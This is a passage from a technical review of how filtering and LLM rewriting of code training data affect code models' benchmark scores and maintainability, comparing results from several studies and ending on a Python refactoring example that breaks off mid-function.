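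The Pylint filter raised the HumanEval score by 1.6 points and the HumanEval+ score by 2.1. Such small differences could easily be due to chance, since there was only one training run per dataset. Between 30 and 40 billion tokens, the score of the model trained on unfiltered code rose from 34.0 to 36.6, a bigger change than the filter's effect. After 10 billion tokens, the Pylint-filtered model scored lower than the one with only the syntax check. Fujii and colleagues also tried keeping only files with comments in English or Japanese. This lowered the HumanEval score by 1.0 and raised the HumanEval+ score by 0.4, and it's hard to draw a conclusion from those changes.

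The filters look somewhat better in a second comparison. Rewriting the unfiltered files for style gave a HumanEval score of 46.46, and rewriting the filtered ones gave 48.60. The gap on HumanEval+ was only 0.4 points. The filters probably help a little, and they run on ordinary processors and use negligible computing power compared with rewriting.

Fujii and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B score the files that passed the Pylint filter, using ten criteria based on Google's style guide for Python. Dropping files that scored below 6 added 0.06 points on HumanEval and 0.85 on HumanEval+. Llama could read names and comments, which Pylint can't, but filtering by its scores barely improved the trained model's test results.

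A model trained on the Python part of Stack-Edu, which is filtered for educational value, scored 36.95, almost exactly the same as the model trained on unfiltered files. The two collections start from different selections of GitHub code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Stack-Edu classifier. Still, the result differs sharply from phi-1's. One likely reason is that phi-1's filter selected the code a small model first learned from, while Llama 3.1 had already learned to program and code made up less than a fifth of its further training.

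### What rewriting added

For the style rewrite, Llama 3.3 70B assessed each file against the same ten criteria, suggested improvements and wrote a better version. It added docstrings and type hints, renamed variables and functions, and split up long functions. The HumanEval score rose by 9.2 points, compared with 2.6 for both filters combined.

Fujii and colleagues then found three recurring problems in the resulting model's code. Some of it imported nonexistent libraries or called undefined functions, some used slow algorithms, and some did little more than print a constant. To remove these faults from the training data, the rewrite for content prompts Llama 3.3 70B to make each file self-contained and efficient, and to turn files that are too simple into something "more educational and useful". This rewrite added another 5.4 points.

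Together, the two rewrites raised the HumanEval score by 14.5 points. Fujii and colleagues also trained a different model, Qwen2 7B, on 20 billion tokens, and it scored 10.3 points higher with the final corpus than with Stack-Edu. The improvement is therefore not limited to Llama models, but it has several possible causes.

Llama 3.3 70B is a much stronger programmer than the 8-billion-parameter model that trained on its output. When it replaces a slow algorithm or expands a trivial file, it adds knowledge that the original file didn't contain. Fujii and colleagues argue that the gains come from better data and not from the larger model's ability to follow instructions, since the corpus contains only code. But code alone can pass on knowledge of programming. To separate the effect of this added knowledge from the effect of style, they would need a control in which the same model rewrote the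 files without improving their style.

Another possible cause is format. HumanEval gives the model a function header and a docstring. The style rewrite adds docstrings and type hints to millions of functions, so the model trains on much more of the kind of code that the benchmark requires.

The rewriter may also have memorized benchmark problems and reproduced versions of them. Fujii and colleagues found no near-copies of HumanEval prompts in the corpus. They tested for subtler leakage in their mathematics corpus, using a mathematics benchmark released after the rewriter's training data ended. That test can't rule out leakage in the code corpus, because HumanEval is older than the rewriter.

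When half the code had the style rewrite and half had only the filters, the model scored 41.16 on HumanEval, less than a fifth of the way from the filtered score to the fully rewritten one. The result comes from a single run, but it suggests that the unrewritten half keeps the model from settling into the style that suits HumanEval. If each rewritten file simply taught the model a bit more about programming, half the files should have produced more of the gain.

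### The MBPP problem

The style rewrite lowered the MBPP score by about 10 points compared with Pylint filtering alone. Some of MBPP's functions have names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, which mix capitals and underscores. Python's style guide recommends lower case with underscores, so the rewriter changed names like this throughout the training data. The trained model then did the same in its answers:

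```python
def is_power_of_two(number: int) -> bool:
    """Return whether the number is a power of two."""
    return number > 0 and number & (number - 1) == 0
```

The function is correct. But if the test calls `is_Power_Of_Two(8)`, Python reports that no such function exists, and the solution fails.

Fujii and colleagues had switched off the Pylint filter's naming rule, so the filter didn't cause this problem. Even with the rule on, the filter would only have made unusual names rarer, whereas the rewriter could remove them from almost every file.

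Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP from their evaluation because the naming mismatch hides what the model can do. That is reasonable for measuring skill at algorithms, but programmers often have to use names that other code already depends on. If a project uses `is_Power_Of_Two` everywhere, the idiomatic choice is to keep that name, and a model that corrects it breaks the program.

Gupta and colleagues found a much larger drop. Their rewriter, gpt-oss-20b, added tests, documentation and error handling to human-written files in 15 languages and made them follow official style guides. They took a 3-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 12 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion tokens of code:

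| Code used for training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Raw files | 28.7 | 58.7 |
| Rewritten files | 40.9 | 5.6 |
| Half raw, half rewritten | 30.5 | 60.3 |
| Rewritten files plus generated exercises | 51.2 | 33.3 |

Rewriting greatly raised the model's HumanEval score but caused its MBPP score to collapse, so either benchmark alone would be misleading. Mixing in raw code restored the MBPP score but removed most of the HumanEval gain.

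Gupta and colleagues also blame the names, and a later experiment supports this explanation. After 600 billion tokens, a model trained on a mixture of rewritten and generated data scored 43.9 on MBPP, while one trained on raw code scored 52.9. They then fine-tuned both models on five million Python tasks with solutions, which raised the first model's score to 63.2 and the second's to 57.4. The first model is unlikely to have lost the ability to solve these exercises, since it overtook the second after the same fine-tuning.

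Names may not fully explain the lower scores. The model trained on rewritten files also did worse than the raw-code model in all five other languages that Gupta and colleagues tested. In JavaScript, its score fell from 26.1 to 7.1, and in Go from 74.7 to 63.5. Mixing in raw code reversed both drops. The Java score fell from 20.7 to 3.7 and was 3.8 with the mixture, but the Java results look unreliable because the paper lists both 23.0 and 0.0 for what appears to be the same model.

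### Rubric filters compared with simpler ones

In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a rubric filter over a longer training run. They built a 3-billion-parameter model and ran more than 200 experiments to choose its training data. One compared a simple rule-based filter with scoring by gpt-oss-120b, which applied the criteria from *Seed-Coder*. Each run used 500 billion tokens.

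| Filter | HumanEval | EvalPlus | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 54.43 | 48.58 | 42.40 |
| Rubric scores | 54.70 | 48.39 | 45.80 |

The rubric filter made almost no difference on HumanEval or EvalPlus, a stricter test suite, but added 3.4 points on MBPP. Qin and colleagues suggest that clear examples matter most for learning the basics, which MBPP tests. They also conclude that filtering alone may not be enough to get much more out of code data.

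Gupta and colleagues, in contrast, found that higher-quality files helped more on HumanEval than on MBPP. They divided raw Python files by quality score and trained on 10 billion tokens from each group. The high-scoring files led to a HumanEval score of 29.9, compared with 26.2 for the low-scoring ones, but the MBPP scores were nearly the same, at 53.4 and 52.6. These differences overstate the benefit of filtering, because a developer without a filter would train on both groups and probably get scores in between.

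The two experiments used different scorers and baselines, so they don't contradict each other. But the explanation that quality filters mainly help with basic exercises doesn't fit both results. A simpler reading is that filtering human-written files by score usually gives a small improvement, and that details of the data or chance determine which benchmark shows it.

*Seed-Coder* provides less evidence. It compares benchmark curves during pretraining for data filtered with minimal rules and data that also went through language-model filters. ByteDance presents the curves as a glimpse of how effective the filters are. ByteDance's GitHub filter drops so few files that its effect would probably be small anyway.

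### How filters lose hard tasks

A corpus of 37 million files can lose a third of them and still cover most kinds of programming. Filtering solutions to a fixed set of tasks is riskier, because a task disappears from the training set if the filter removes all of its solutions.

This is mainly why benchmark results fell when Meta filtered the Llama 3 coding samples written by its own models, keeping only those that passed its judge's checks for both correctness and style.

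*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give the size of the drop, but a made-up example shows how the loss can happen. Suppose a developer has 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, with one sample for each. The judge accepts 90% of the easy samples and 40% of the hard ones as correct. It then approves the style of 80% of the accepted easy samples and 50% of the accepted hard ones. Hard solutions tend to be longer and more complicated, so a judge has more to object to.

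| Stage | Easy | Hard | Share that is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Judged correct | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| Judged correct and good in style | 576 | 40 | 6.5% |

If h is the share of hard tasks at the start and the filter keeps a fraction k_h of hard samples and k_e of easy ones, the share afterwards is

h × k_h / (h × k_h + (1 − h) × k_e)

In this case, the share is 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72), or about 0.065. The filter affects this share only through the ratio of k_h to k_e. A strict filter that keeps a tenth of both groups leaves the balance unchanged, while a lenient one can distort it if it keeps the two groups at different rates.

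Requiring correct solutions also removes hard tasks, but this is difficult to avoid because training on wrong solutions is usually worse. The losses from the style requirement are easier to avoid. In the example, it discards 40 correct solutions to hard tasks, half of all the developer had. The model might have learned more from an ugly solution to a hard task than from another elegant solution to an easy one.

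Revising rejected samples, as Meta did, returns hard tasks to the training set. If the developer in the example revised 80 of the rejected hard samples until the judge accepted them, the set would have 120 hard samples out of 696, or 17%.

Drawing more samples would also help. Each sample for a hard task has a 20% chance of passing both checks. With ten independent samples per task, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In practice the chance would be lower, because some tasks are beyond the model and all ten samples would fail. Best-of-n selection among the correct solutions would avoid a fixed standard of style.

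Before training, developers can check for this problem with little effort by comparing how many easy and hard tasks the filter keeps. The share of tests that a model's samples pass is a convenient measure of difficulty. A filter that looks harmless on average may remove most of the tasks from which the model has the most to learn.

### Why rewriting often beats discarding

If very few files on a topic are clear and self-contained, a filter must either keep unclear ones or leave the model with little to learn from on that topic. Rewriting the unclear files can fix them while keeping the topic in the training data.

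Fujii and colleagues compared filtering with rewriting most directly, using Llama 3.3 70B to both score and rewrite the Pylint-filtered files. Dropping low-scoring files raised the HumanEval score by 0.06 points, while rewriting for style raised it by 9.15. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided files by quality. Training on rewritten low-scoring files gave a HumanEval score of 36.6, compared with 29.9 for unchanged high-scoring files. Rewritten high-scoring files gave only a slightly better result, 38.4. On MBPP, however, the model trained on rewritten low-scoring files scored 2.1.

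Rewriting code takes a lot of compute. For SwallowCode, the style rewrite took an estimated 23,703 hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. That is 22% more than scoring the same files and 15 times as much as one of the team's 50-billion-token training runs. At the same processing speeds, the content rewrite would take roughly another 13,000 hours. Fujii and colleagues argue that others can reuse the corpus, which spreads the compute over many models. That argument is weaker for self-training, where each round produces new code to rewrite.

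Rewriting can also break programs. In a sample of 100,000 SwallowCode files, 0.73% had syntax errors after the style rewrite and 0.46% after the content rewrite. Those rates are low, but a syntax check can't detect programs that run and give wrong answers. Fujii and colleagues had no practical way to check the whole corpus for such errors, but the developer of a self-training loop can rerun the tests after the rewrite.

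Rewriting also makes the training code less varied, which is a less visible drawback. When one model rewrites millions of files with one prompt, they all end up with similar names, comments and structure. Gupta and colleagues found that repeated exposure to the rewritten files lowered test scores. A model that went through them five times scored 35.4 on HumanEval, compared with 40.9 after a single shorter run.

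Gupta and colleagues also tried weaker rewriters, training on 10 billion tokens of Python each time. Training on code rewritten by gpt-oss-20b led to scores of 34.1 on HumanEval and 5.6 on MBPP. Code rewritten by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, led to 38.4 and 63.0. They think the smaller model standardised the code less and so preserved more of the original variety. Its files were also less than half as long on average, so the same number of tokens covered more than twice as many, which may have helped.

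The main uncertainty for self-training is whether rewriting still works when a model rewrites its own code. In SwallowCode and in Gupta and colleagues' main experiments, a capable model rewrote human-written files and a smaller model trained on the result. A model that revises its own samples has no stronger model to learn from, so the large gains from SwallowCode may not carry over. Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that revision can still be worthwhile because it keeps hard tasks in the training data.

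### What a higher pass@1 can't show

A better test score doesn't prove that a filter found better code, because a filter can raise pass@1 by removing files that are hardly programs, such as the configuration and data files that Qin and colleagues' rubric targets. Removing these files is useful, but the resulting gain doesn't show whether the filter can tell a maintainable program from an unmaintainable one.

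A filter or rewriter can also raise pass@1 by making the training data look more like the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues replaced 5% of each of two rewritten corpora with raw code to test how robust their gains were. The HumanEval score fell from 43.9 to 37.2 with SwallowCode and from 48.2 to 41.5 with a corpus by Nvidia. Part of the original advantage probably came from learning to answer in a form that suits HumanEval, which a little raw code was enough to disrupt, because the change seems too small to have made the models that much worse at programming.

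Training code that a judge rates lower can even produce higher test scores. Gupta and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare rewritten Python files with files from Nvidia's rewritten corpus. It preferred the gpt-oss-20b version in 94.2% of comparisons and the Gemma version in only 44.2%, but the model trained on the Gemma version scored higher on both HumanEval and MBPP. The judge was rating features such as technical depth, while the MBPP result depended heavily on function names, so these results don't show that the judge was wrong or that worse code improves test scores.

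The same caution applies when scores fall. Replacing `is_Power_Of_Two` with `is_power_of_two` throughout a training set contributed to one of the largest score drops in any of these experiments, even though the change doesn't make the code harder to maintain and most Python programmers would prefer the new name.

A fairer test would hold the tasks and the rewriter constant. One model could rewrite each program twice, once to make it easier to change and once only to vary the wording, and the developer would keep only pairs in which both versions pass the tests and have similar lengths. If training on the easier-to-change versions gave a higher pass@1 than training on the others, that would be evidence that maintainable code helps a model learn to solve problems. Pass@1 wouldn't measure whether the model had also learned to write maintainable code.

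## What quality filters do to the code a model writes

Researchers have to examine a model's code to find out whether a filter has made it clearer, and they seldom do so thoroughly. Kadam reviewed 124 studies that use training to improve generated code, and only 15 measured an aspect of quality that the training didn't target.

### Dropping the functions that an analyzer flags

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on human-written code. They extracted Python functions from The Stack, a large public collection of source code, and paired each one with a description from its docstring. They also deleted inline comments and ran an automatic formatter on every function, so the experiment doesn't cover comments or layout.

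Improta and colleagues filtered 4.4 million training functions with Semgrep, a static analyzer that searches code for known bad patterns. Semgrep reported at least one problem in 4.98% of the functions and syntax errors in another 0.8%. They fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on the full set and another on the 4.16 million functions that passed. Each model then wrote 551,641 functions from new descriptions, and Semgrep checked the results.

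| Generated functions | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| With a flagged problem | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| With a syntax error | 7.13% | 6.68% |

The model trained on filtered code wrote 63% fewer flagged functions than the model trained on unfiltered code (about 11,900 versus 32,300), and the two models' code was about equally likely to be correct. This is good evidence that models copy bad patterns from their training code, because the filter removed less than 6% of the training functions and little else differed between the two runs.

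Syntax errors barely declined, although the filter had removed every function in which Semgrep found one. Most of these errors probably come from the small model's limited skill rather than from imitation, and filtering the fine-tuning data can do little about that. Some of the remaining flagged patterns may come from DeepSeek-Coder's original training on two trillion tokens, which the filter didn't affect.

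The experiment provides much less evidence about maintainability. Of the 686 Semgrep rules that Improta and colleagues used, 582 concern security and only 16 concern maintainability. The rest cover correctness, best practice, compatibility and performance. Even a very convoluted function can pass unless it matches one of the 16 maintainability rules.

The choice of rules also affects how bad the training data looks. Improta and colleagues cite earlier work by Siddiq and others, who found code smells in 39% to 97% of the samples in three smaller datasets. The large gap between those figures and 4.98% probably reflects the rules as much as the code.

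### Repairing functions instead of dropping them

In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the flawed functions and had a language model repair them. They used the Python part of CodeSearchNet, which contains 450,000 human-written functions from GitHub with descriptions. SonarQube found about 203,000 code smells of the ten most common types. Two thirds were names that broke a naming convention, and another sixth were functions with high cognitive complexity.

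The cleaning tool, SmellCC, removed 91.6% of the code smells. In a subset of 50 testable projects, it removed 96.8% of them, and 91.3% of the code still worked correctly afterward. Some of the cleaned functions therefore probably no longer match their descriptions.

After fine-tuning on the cleaned functions, DeepSeek-V2 wrote 79.6% fewer code smells and Qwen-Coder 83.1% fewer. These reductions are relative to the original models, so they combine the effect of cleaning with the effect of fine-tuning on CodeSearchNet. Separating the two requires a comparison with a model trained on the uncleaned versions of the same functions, as in Improta and colleagues' experiment.

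Naming may account for most of the reduction. In a preliminary test, Xue and colleagues had three untuned models write 1,000 functions each, and SonarQube found 446 smells in the results, 324 of which were naming violations. If the fine-tuned models started with a similar mix, they could remove 73% of their smells by learning to format names. That would make the code more consistent, but it wouldn't simplify any logic, and it could cause the same naming mismatches as the SwallowCode rewrite.

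SmellCC cleaned the data, while SonarQube counted the smells in the original data and in the untuned models' code. Using separate tools is better than using one, but if both work from the same list of smells, a lower count from either tool shows only that the model avoids the smells on that list.

Xue and colleagues also asked ten experienced developers what they would do with generated snippets. The developers accepted 83.3% of the snippets without smells and wanted to refactor 76.7% of those with smells. However, before seeing each pair of snippets, they read a description of the smell and saw an example, so they knew what fault to look for. The study can't show how much the smells would have bothered them without that preparation.

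### Where smells and maintainability scores disagree

Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, compared five ways to improve a training set of human-written solutions:

- synthesis: a stronger model writes new solutions;
- refactoring: tools restructure the existing solutions without changing what they do;
- cleaning: a filter removes faulty or low-quality solutions;
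- selection: a ranker keeps only the best solutions;
- augmentation: a program adds variants of the existing solutions that behave identically.

Only cleaning and selection are quality filters as this report uses the term. The team tried one technique of each kind on four models from the Qwen and Llama families and three sets of programming exercises, for 12 settings in total. It measured the generated code by pass@1, the Maintainability Index, and a smell score where higher is better.

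Synthesis improved pass@1 the most, by 60.8% on APPS, 74.1% on CodeContests and 12.2% on MBPP. It also did best on smells, but it lowered the Maintainability Index. These are the average relative changes:

| Technique | Smell score | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | +39.9% | −5.1% |
| Selection | +25.7% | +8.1% |
| Augmentation | +22.7% | −4.2% |
| Refactoring | Smaller or less consistent gain | +4.2% |
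| Cleaning | Smaller or less consistent gain | +2.7% |

The best method is synthesis if judged by smells and selection if judged by the index. Kuang and colleagues attribute the lower index after synthesis and augmentation to more complex code, but length may also explain much of it, since the index depends heavily on the number of lines. For a program that scores 100 on the original version of the index, 37% more lines would lower the score by 5%. A model that solves more of the hard contest problems will probably write longer programs on average, which would lower the index even if they were all well written.

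Both filters improved the smell score and the index, which is encouraging, but a filter that keeps shorter programs would raise the index even if they were no easier to change.

Combining two techniques rarely helped with correctness, and no pair consistently beat synthesis alone. Nearly all pairs did reduce smells, improving the smell score by an average of 18% to 63%, and synthesis with refactoring had the strongest effect. Kuang and colleagues conclude that no single technique is best for correctness, smells and maintainability at once, so developers should choose according to their goal.

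### When the filter and the evaluation share a tool

Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to select which functions to drop from the training data and to count the problems in the new code, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a model's code has 20 problems per 1,000 lines, and an analyzer can detect 10 of them. After the developer filters the training data with that analyzer, it detects only 4 per 1,000 lines in the model's new code. The problems it can't detect might have become rarer, stayed the same or become more common.

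| | Detected | Undetected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After, if the model writes better code in general | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| After, if it only learns the analyzer's rules | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| After, if it trades one kind of problem for another | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The analyzer would report a 60% improvement in all three cases. Fewer findings show that the model learned to follow the analyzer's rules. That can be useful, especially if the rules describe real security holes, but it isn't evidence that the code has become easier to maintain.

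False alarms add to the problem. If an analyzer wrongly flags a useful construct, the filter removes good examples of it and the model learns to avoid it. The analyzer then scores this as an improvement too.

Some evaluations score a model with the same tool that supplied its training signal. Kadam points out that in the CodeUltraFeedback project, GPT-3.5 labelled the training data and also judged the trained model. REAL, a reinforcement-learning method, evaluates code with the same program-analysis detectors that supply its reward.

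The remedy is to evaluate the code with a quality measure that was not used in the filter or reward. A different linter may not be enough, since many linters enforce the same conventions.

### A comparison with best-of-4

In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Kadam used several held-out instruments in an experiment that accompanies the literature review. The experiment tests a quality filter more thoroughly than the other studies here. It covers four models but fine-tunes only two, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The latter uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters at a time.

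The filter kept solutions that passed their tests and had no findings from the analyzers. Kadam fine-tuned both Gemma models on these solutions and compared the tuned models with the untuned ones. Every model used best-of-4 sampling. A test gate dropped programs that failed the examples in the task description, and a ranker kept the remaining program with the lowest weighted total of findings from Pylint and two security tools, Bandit and Safety.

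The tuned and untuned models had the same number of attempts and the same ranker, so any difference between them should come from the training. Many studies compare a new technique with a single sample from an ordinary model, which makes the technique look better if it also uses more attempts.

The main text describes the training data as "test-passing, finding-free solutions" but doesn't identify who wrote them. The experiment could have tested self-training or distillation from a stronger model, so it can't show whether a model can improve by filtering its own code.

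SonarQube counted maintainability issues in the generated code. It isn't a held-out instrument here, because its counts include the reports of the analyzers that did the filtering. The held-out instruments were cognitive complexity and a rating from 1 to 5 by Claude Opus 5.5, with a control for length. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, and several people also rated the code. This is how the two Gemma models did:

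| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines (31B) | Issues per 1,000 lines (26B) | Complexity (31B) | Complexity (26B) | Judge (31B) | Judge (26B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 26.52 | 28.89 | 9.83 | 9.69 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Best-of-4 | 19.23 | 20.65 | 8.86 | 9.91 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Best-of-4 after filtered fine-tuning | 16.73 | 18.08 | 8.46 | 9.61 | 4.54 | 4.37 |
| Margin of error for a difference | 2.17 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

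Fine-tuning on filtered solutions lowered the number of issues by 13% for the larger model and 12% for the smaller one, both more than the margin of error. On the held-out instruments, the only change beyond the margin was a 0.10 gain in the smaller model's rating from the Opus judge. The models clearly learned to avoid what the analyzers report, but it is much less certain whether their code improved in other ways.

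Best-of-4 without training had a larger effect. Compared with a single sample, it reduced the issues by more than a quarter and raised the judge's rating by 0.74 for the larger model and 0.31 for the smaller one. The judge played no part in the selection, so choosing the passing program with the fewest findings seemed to pick better code. Part of the gain may come from the test gate, though, because broken programs may also be harder to read.

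This supports using analyzers to rank outputs, at least when choosing among four samples. But once a developer ranks outputs this way, training on filtered code seems to add little that a judge would notice.

The benchmark prompts already specify a particular quality, such as a naming style or short functions, so the experiment measures only how much each method adds to an explicit request. It doesn't cover the code models write by default, where training may matter most. Kadam also included programs that failed their tests when measuring issues, complexity and ratings, so a method that produced more short, broken programs could look better than it was.

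### Preference tuning, reinforcement learning and an analyzer loop

Kadam also used the analyzers to train the Gemma models with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Preference tuning takes two solutions that both pass the tests and makes the model more likely to write the one with fewer findings. Reinforcement learning rewards programs that pass the tests and have no findings.

A third method, the analyzer loop, involves no training. The model writes a program, gets up to three findings from the analyzer and revises the code. The loop keeps a revision only if it passes the public tests and has fewer findings than before.

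| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines (31B) | Issues per 1,000 lines (26B) | Complexity (31B) | Complexity (26B) | Judge (31B) | Judge (26B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 19.23 | 20.65 | 8.86 | 9.91 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Best-of-4 after preference tuning | 15.08 | 16.68 | 8.73 | 9.71 | 4.51 | 4.19 |
| Best-of-4 after reinforcement learning | 12.93 | 13.96 | 8.39 | 9.37 | 4.51 | 4.44 |
| Analyzer loop | 10.19 | 10.80 | 9.01 | 9.44 | 3.94 | 3.84 |

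Reinforcement learning removed about a third of the issues that remained after best-of-4 sampling. It was also the only one of the three training methods whose models still produced code with fewer maintainability issues than the untuned models when both drew 16 samples per task. But its changes in complexity were within the margin of error, and the judge's rating rose clearly only for the smaller model, by 0.17. Preference tuning lowered that model's rating by 0.08.

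The results don't rule out a small reduction in complexity. Measured complexity fell by 1% to 5% for both models with all three training methods, but the margins of error are too wide to detect changes of that size. The six differences also aren't independent, because each model's three results share a baseline.

The analyzer loop shows most clearly why a held-out instrument matters. Its code had by far the fewest analyzer issues, about half as many as best-of-4, so it would have ranked first if those were the only measure. But the Opus judge rated its code lower than best-of-4's for all four models in the experiment, by 0.17 to 0.54 points, and the second judge did so for three of them. For the smaller Gemma model, the Opus judge also rated the loop's code lower than a single unrevised sample.

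In this comparison, the loop and the other iterative methods often stopped early, and on average they used only about 60% of their available calls. The loop's code might have received better ratings with more attempts.

### What people thought of the code

Kadam rated 440 of the outputs by hand from 1 to 5, using a written rubric for readability and maintainability. An engineer who was not an author rated 383 of the same outputs. Neither rater knew the automated scores or which model or method had produced each program.

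On average, people rated code from the fine-tuned models 0.05 points higher than code from best-of-4. Code from preference tuning scored 0.02 higher than best-of-4, code from reinforcement learning 0.07 higher, and code from the analyzer loop 0.14 lower. None of these differences is meaningful, because the margin of error is about 0.26. If the sample was spread evenly, each of the three training methods had only about 20 rated programs, so people might have missed a moderate improvement.

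The two raters agreed moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Three more engineers rated 114 of the outputs, and their ratings correlated with the first two raters' average at 0.62. All three work at the author's company, so they may share its habits and preferences.

Kadam's own ratings correlated at −0.81 with the number of issues per program, so programs with more issues tended to get lower ratings. Kadam takes this as evidence that the automated measures track human judgment. But Kadam's ratings agreed more closely with the analyzer than with the other engineer's ratings. This may be because the rubric rewards the same features that the analyzer checks, in which case the ratings are not a fully independent test of the analyzer.

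The correlation is also far stronger than any Scalabrino and colleagues found for the 121 metrics they studied, but they tested how well people understood code, while Kadam's raters gave only their impressions.

Even if the analyzer's issue count correlates strongly with poor code quality across ordinary programs, lowering the count may not improve the code. Programs with many issues may be worse for reasons the analyzer doesn't measure, such as confused logic. If training removes the issues but leaves the logic confused, the count falls and the code is no easier to understand. The analyzer loop's results would fit this explanation.

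### Whether the trained models still solved the tasks

The effect on correctness depended on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, all three training methods lowered the larger Gemma model's score and raised the smaller one's. These are the scores with best-of-4 sampling:

| Training | HumanEval+ (31B) | HumanEval+ (26B) | New contest problems (31B) | New contest problems (26B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 86.4 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
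| Filtered fine-tuning | 87.4 | 88.7 | 27.3 | 24.0 |
| Preference tuning | 85.5 | 90.5 | 28.0 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 92.9 | 28.1 | 22.8 |

The losses of 6 to 9 points on HumanEval+ nearly disappear on contest problems published after the models' training data ended, where every difference is within the margin of error of about 6 points. The HumanEval+ losses are therefore a weaker argument against the filter than they would normally be.

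Kadam offers two explanations. The larger model may have seen HumanEval+ problems during its original training, and fine-tuning may have disturbed its memory of the answers. Alternatively, a model that already solves about 95% of a benchmark has much more room to get worse than to improve. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It suggests that the filter did little harm to the models' ability to solve new problems, although the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points.

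### How much developers can achieve without training

Training on filtered code takes more effort than asking the model for better code, so it should work better. When Kadam added an instruction to write high-quality code and drew a single sample, the number of issues per 1,000 lines rose by 4.0 to 7.1 for all four models, and the programs became 9% to 14% longer. The basic prompts already named a quality requirement, so this shows only that asking again didn't help, not that asking for quality is useless.

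Kadam found that generating four attempts and keeping the one a ranker scores highest (best-of-4) works better than five other ways to spend a similar number of calls: quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a separate reviewer, and retrieval of style guides and examples. The comparisons used measures that the ranker doesn't optimize, including complexity, judge ratings and security tests. None of the five alternatives beat best-of-4 in more than 3 of 16 comparisons.

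A broader test compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B. Only one beat best-of-n on its main measure by more than the margin of error, and with 66 comparisons, about two would do so by chance. Another 22 did worse. Ten of the techniques involve training, and most of these produce only one program per task, so comparing them with several samples from an untuned model may seem unfair. Against best-of-2, three of the ten had better average scores on every measure they targeted, but most of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

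Despite these comparisons, training could still be useful in practice, because best-of-4 generates four programs every time someone uses the model, while fine-tuning is done once. A tuned model that matched best-of-4's code quality in one attempt would be worth having.

Using a stronger model may also help. Kadam found that models that solved a larger share of new contest problems had fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines of code (correlation −0.96 across thirteen current models). The Sonar preprint found no such correlation, but it counted issues only in programs that passed their tests. If Kadam's pattern holds more widely, distilling from a stronger model could improve both correctness and analyzer scores before any quality filter is applied, as synthesis did for Kuang and colleagues.

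### What a held-out instrument adds

When a filter uses Pylint, the trained model has probably learned something beyond Pylint's rules if its code also gets better ratings from people who haven't seen the Pylint results. If only the Pylint score improves, the benefit may be limited to those rules. A measure the filter didn't use therefore helps distinguish between the cases in the 20-problem example, which have similar analyzer results.

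The distinction matters a lot in security, where there are better tests. Of the 66 techniques, 29 aim to make code more secure. Kadam found that 23 of them got fewer warnings from a rule-based security detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that both worked and withstood security tests.

An instrument's independence matters more than its name. Cognitive complexity and Pylint's score use different formulas, but they overlap because Pylint also reports functions with too many branches by default. An LLM judge may share preferences with the model that wrote or selected the training code. The two judges' ratings in Kadam's experiment had a correlation of 0.72, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

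An instrument can also be independent but too imprecise. The larger Gemma model's complexity score had a margin of error of 0.92, or about 10%, so the experiment could easily have missed a 5% improvement. A flat result therefore doesn't prove that the model learned only the rules. Developers can get a more precise answer by testing more tasks, or by comparing only passing solutions to the same task.

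For maintainability, the closest equivalent to a security test is an experiment like Patel and colleagues', in which agents had to change existing code, but it compared agent-written code with human-written code, not filtered training data with unfiltered data. The four studies in this section show that filtering can reduce the faults an analyzer looks for, by between an eighth and nearly two thirds in the two experiments with a fair baseline. None of the four had anyone modify the code that the trained models wrote, so they don't show whether the next programmer to work on it would finish sooner or break less.

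## Whether selecting on the score gives idiomatic code or cosmetic compliance

A model trained on high-scoring code can raise its own score by writing code that is more idiomatic and easier to change, or by cosmetic compliance, meaning changes that raise the score without making the code easier to understand or change. The score alone isn't enough to tell which has happened. The third premise of quality filtering is that the link between score and maintainability still holds after selection. This premise fails if high scores come mostly from cosmetic compliance.

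### One function and four edits

This function works out a delivery charge. Express delivery costs 5 extra, and members pay nothing for weight.

```python
def shipping(weight, express, member):
    if member:
        if express:
            return 5
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        if express:
            return weight * 2 + 5
        else:
            return weight * 2
```

Pylint objects to the missing docstring and to the two `else` branches that follow a `return`. A docstring that restates the signature removes the first message:

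```python
    """Return the shipping for weight, express and member."""
```

The docstring repeats what a reader already knows from the function's first line. A helpful one would give the currency and the unit of weight. The comment `# pylint: disable=no-else-return` removes the other two messages without changing the code itself.

A third edit splits the function to lower its complexity:

```python
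def shipping(weight, express, member):
    if member:
        return shipping_part_one(express)
    return shipping_part_two(weight, express)

def shipping_part_one(express):
    if express:
        return 5
    return 0

def shipping_part_two(weight, express):
    if express:
        return weight * 2 + 5
    return weight * 2
```

And here is a real simplification:

```python
def shipping(weight, express, member):
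    price = 0 if member else weight * 2
    surcharge = 5 if express else 0
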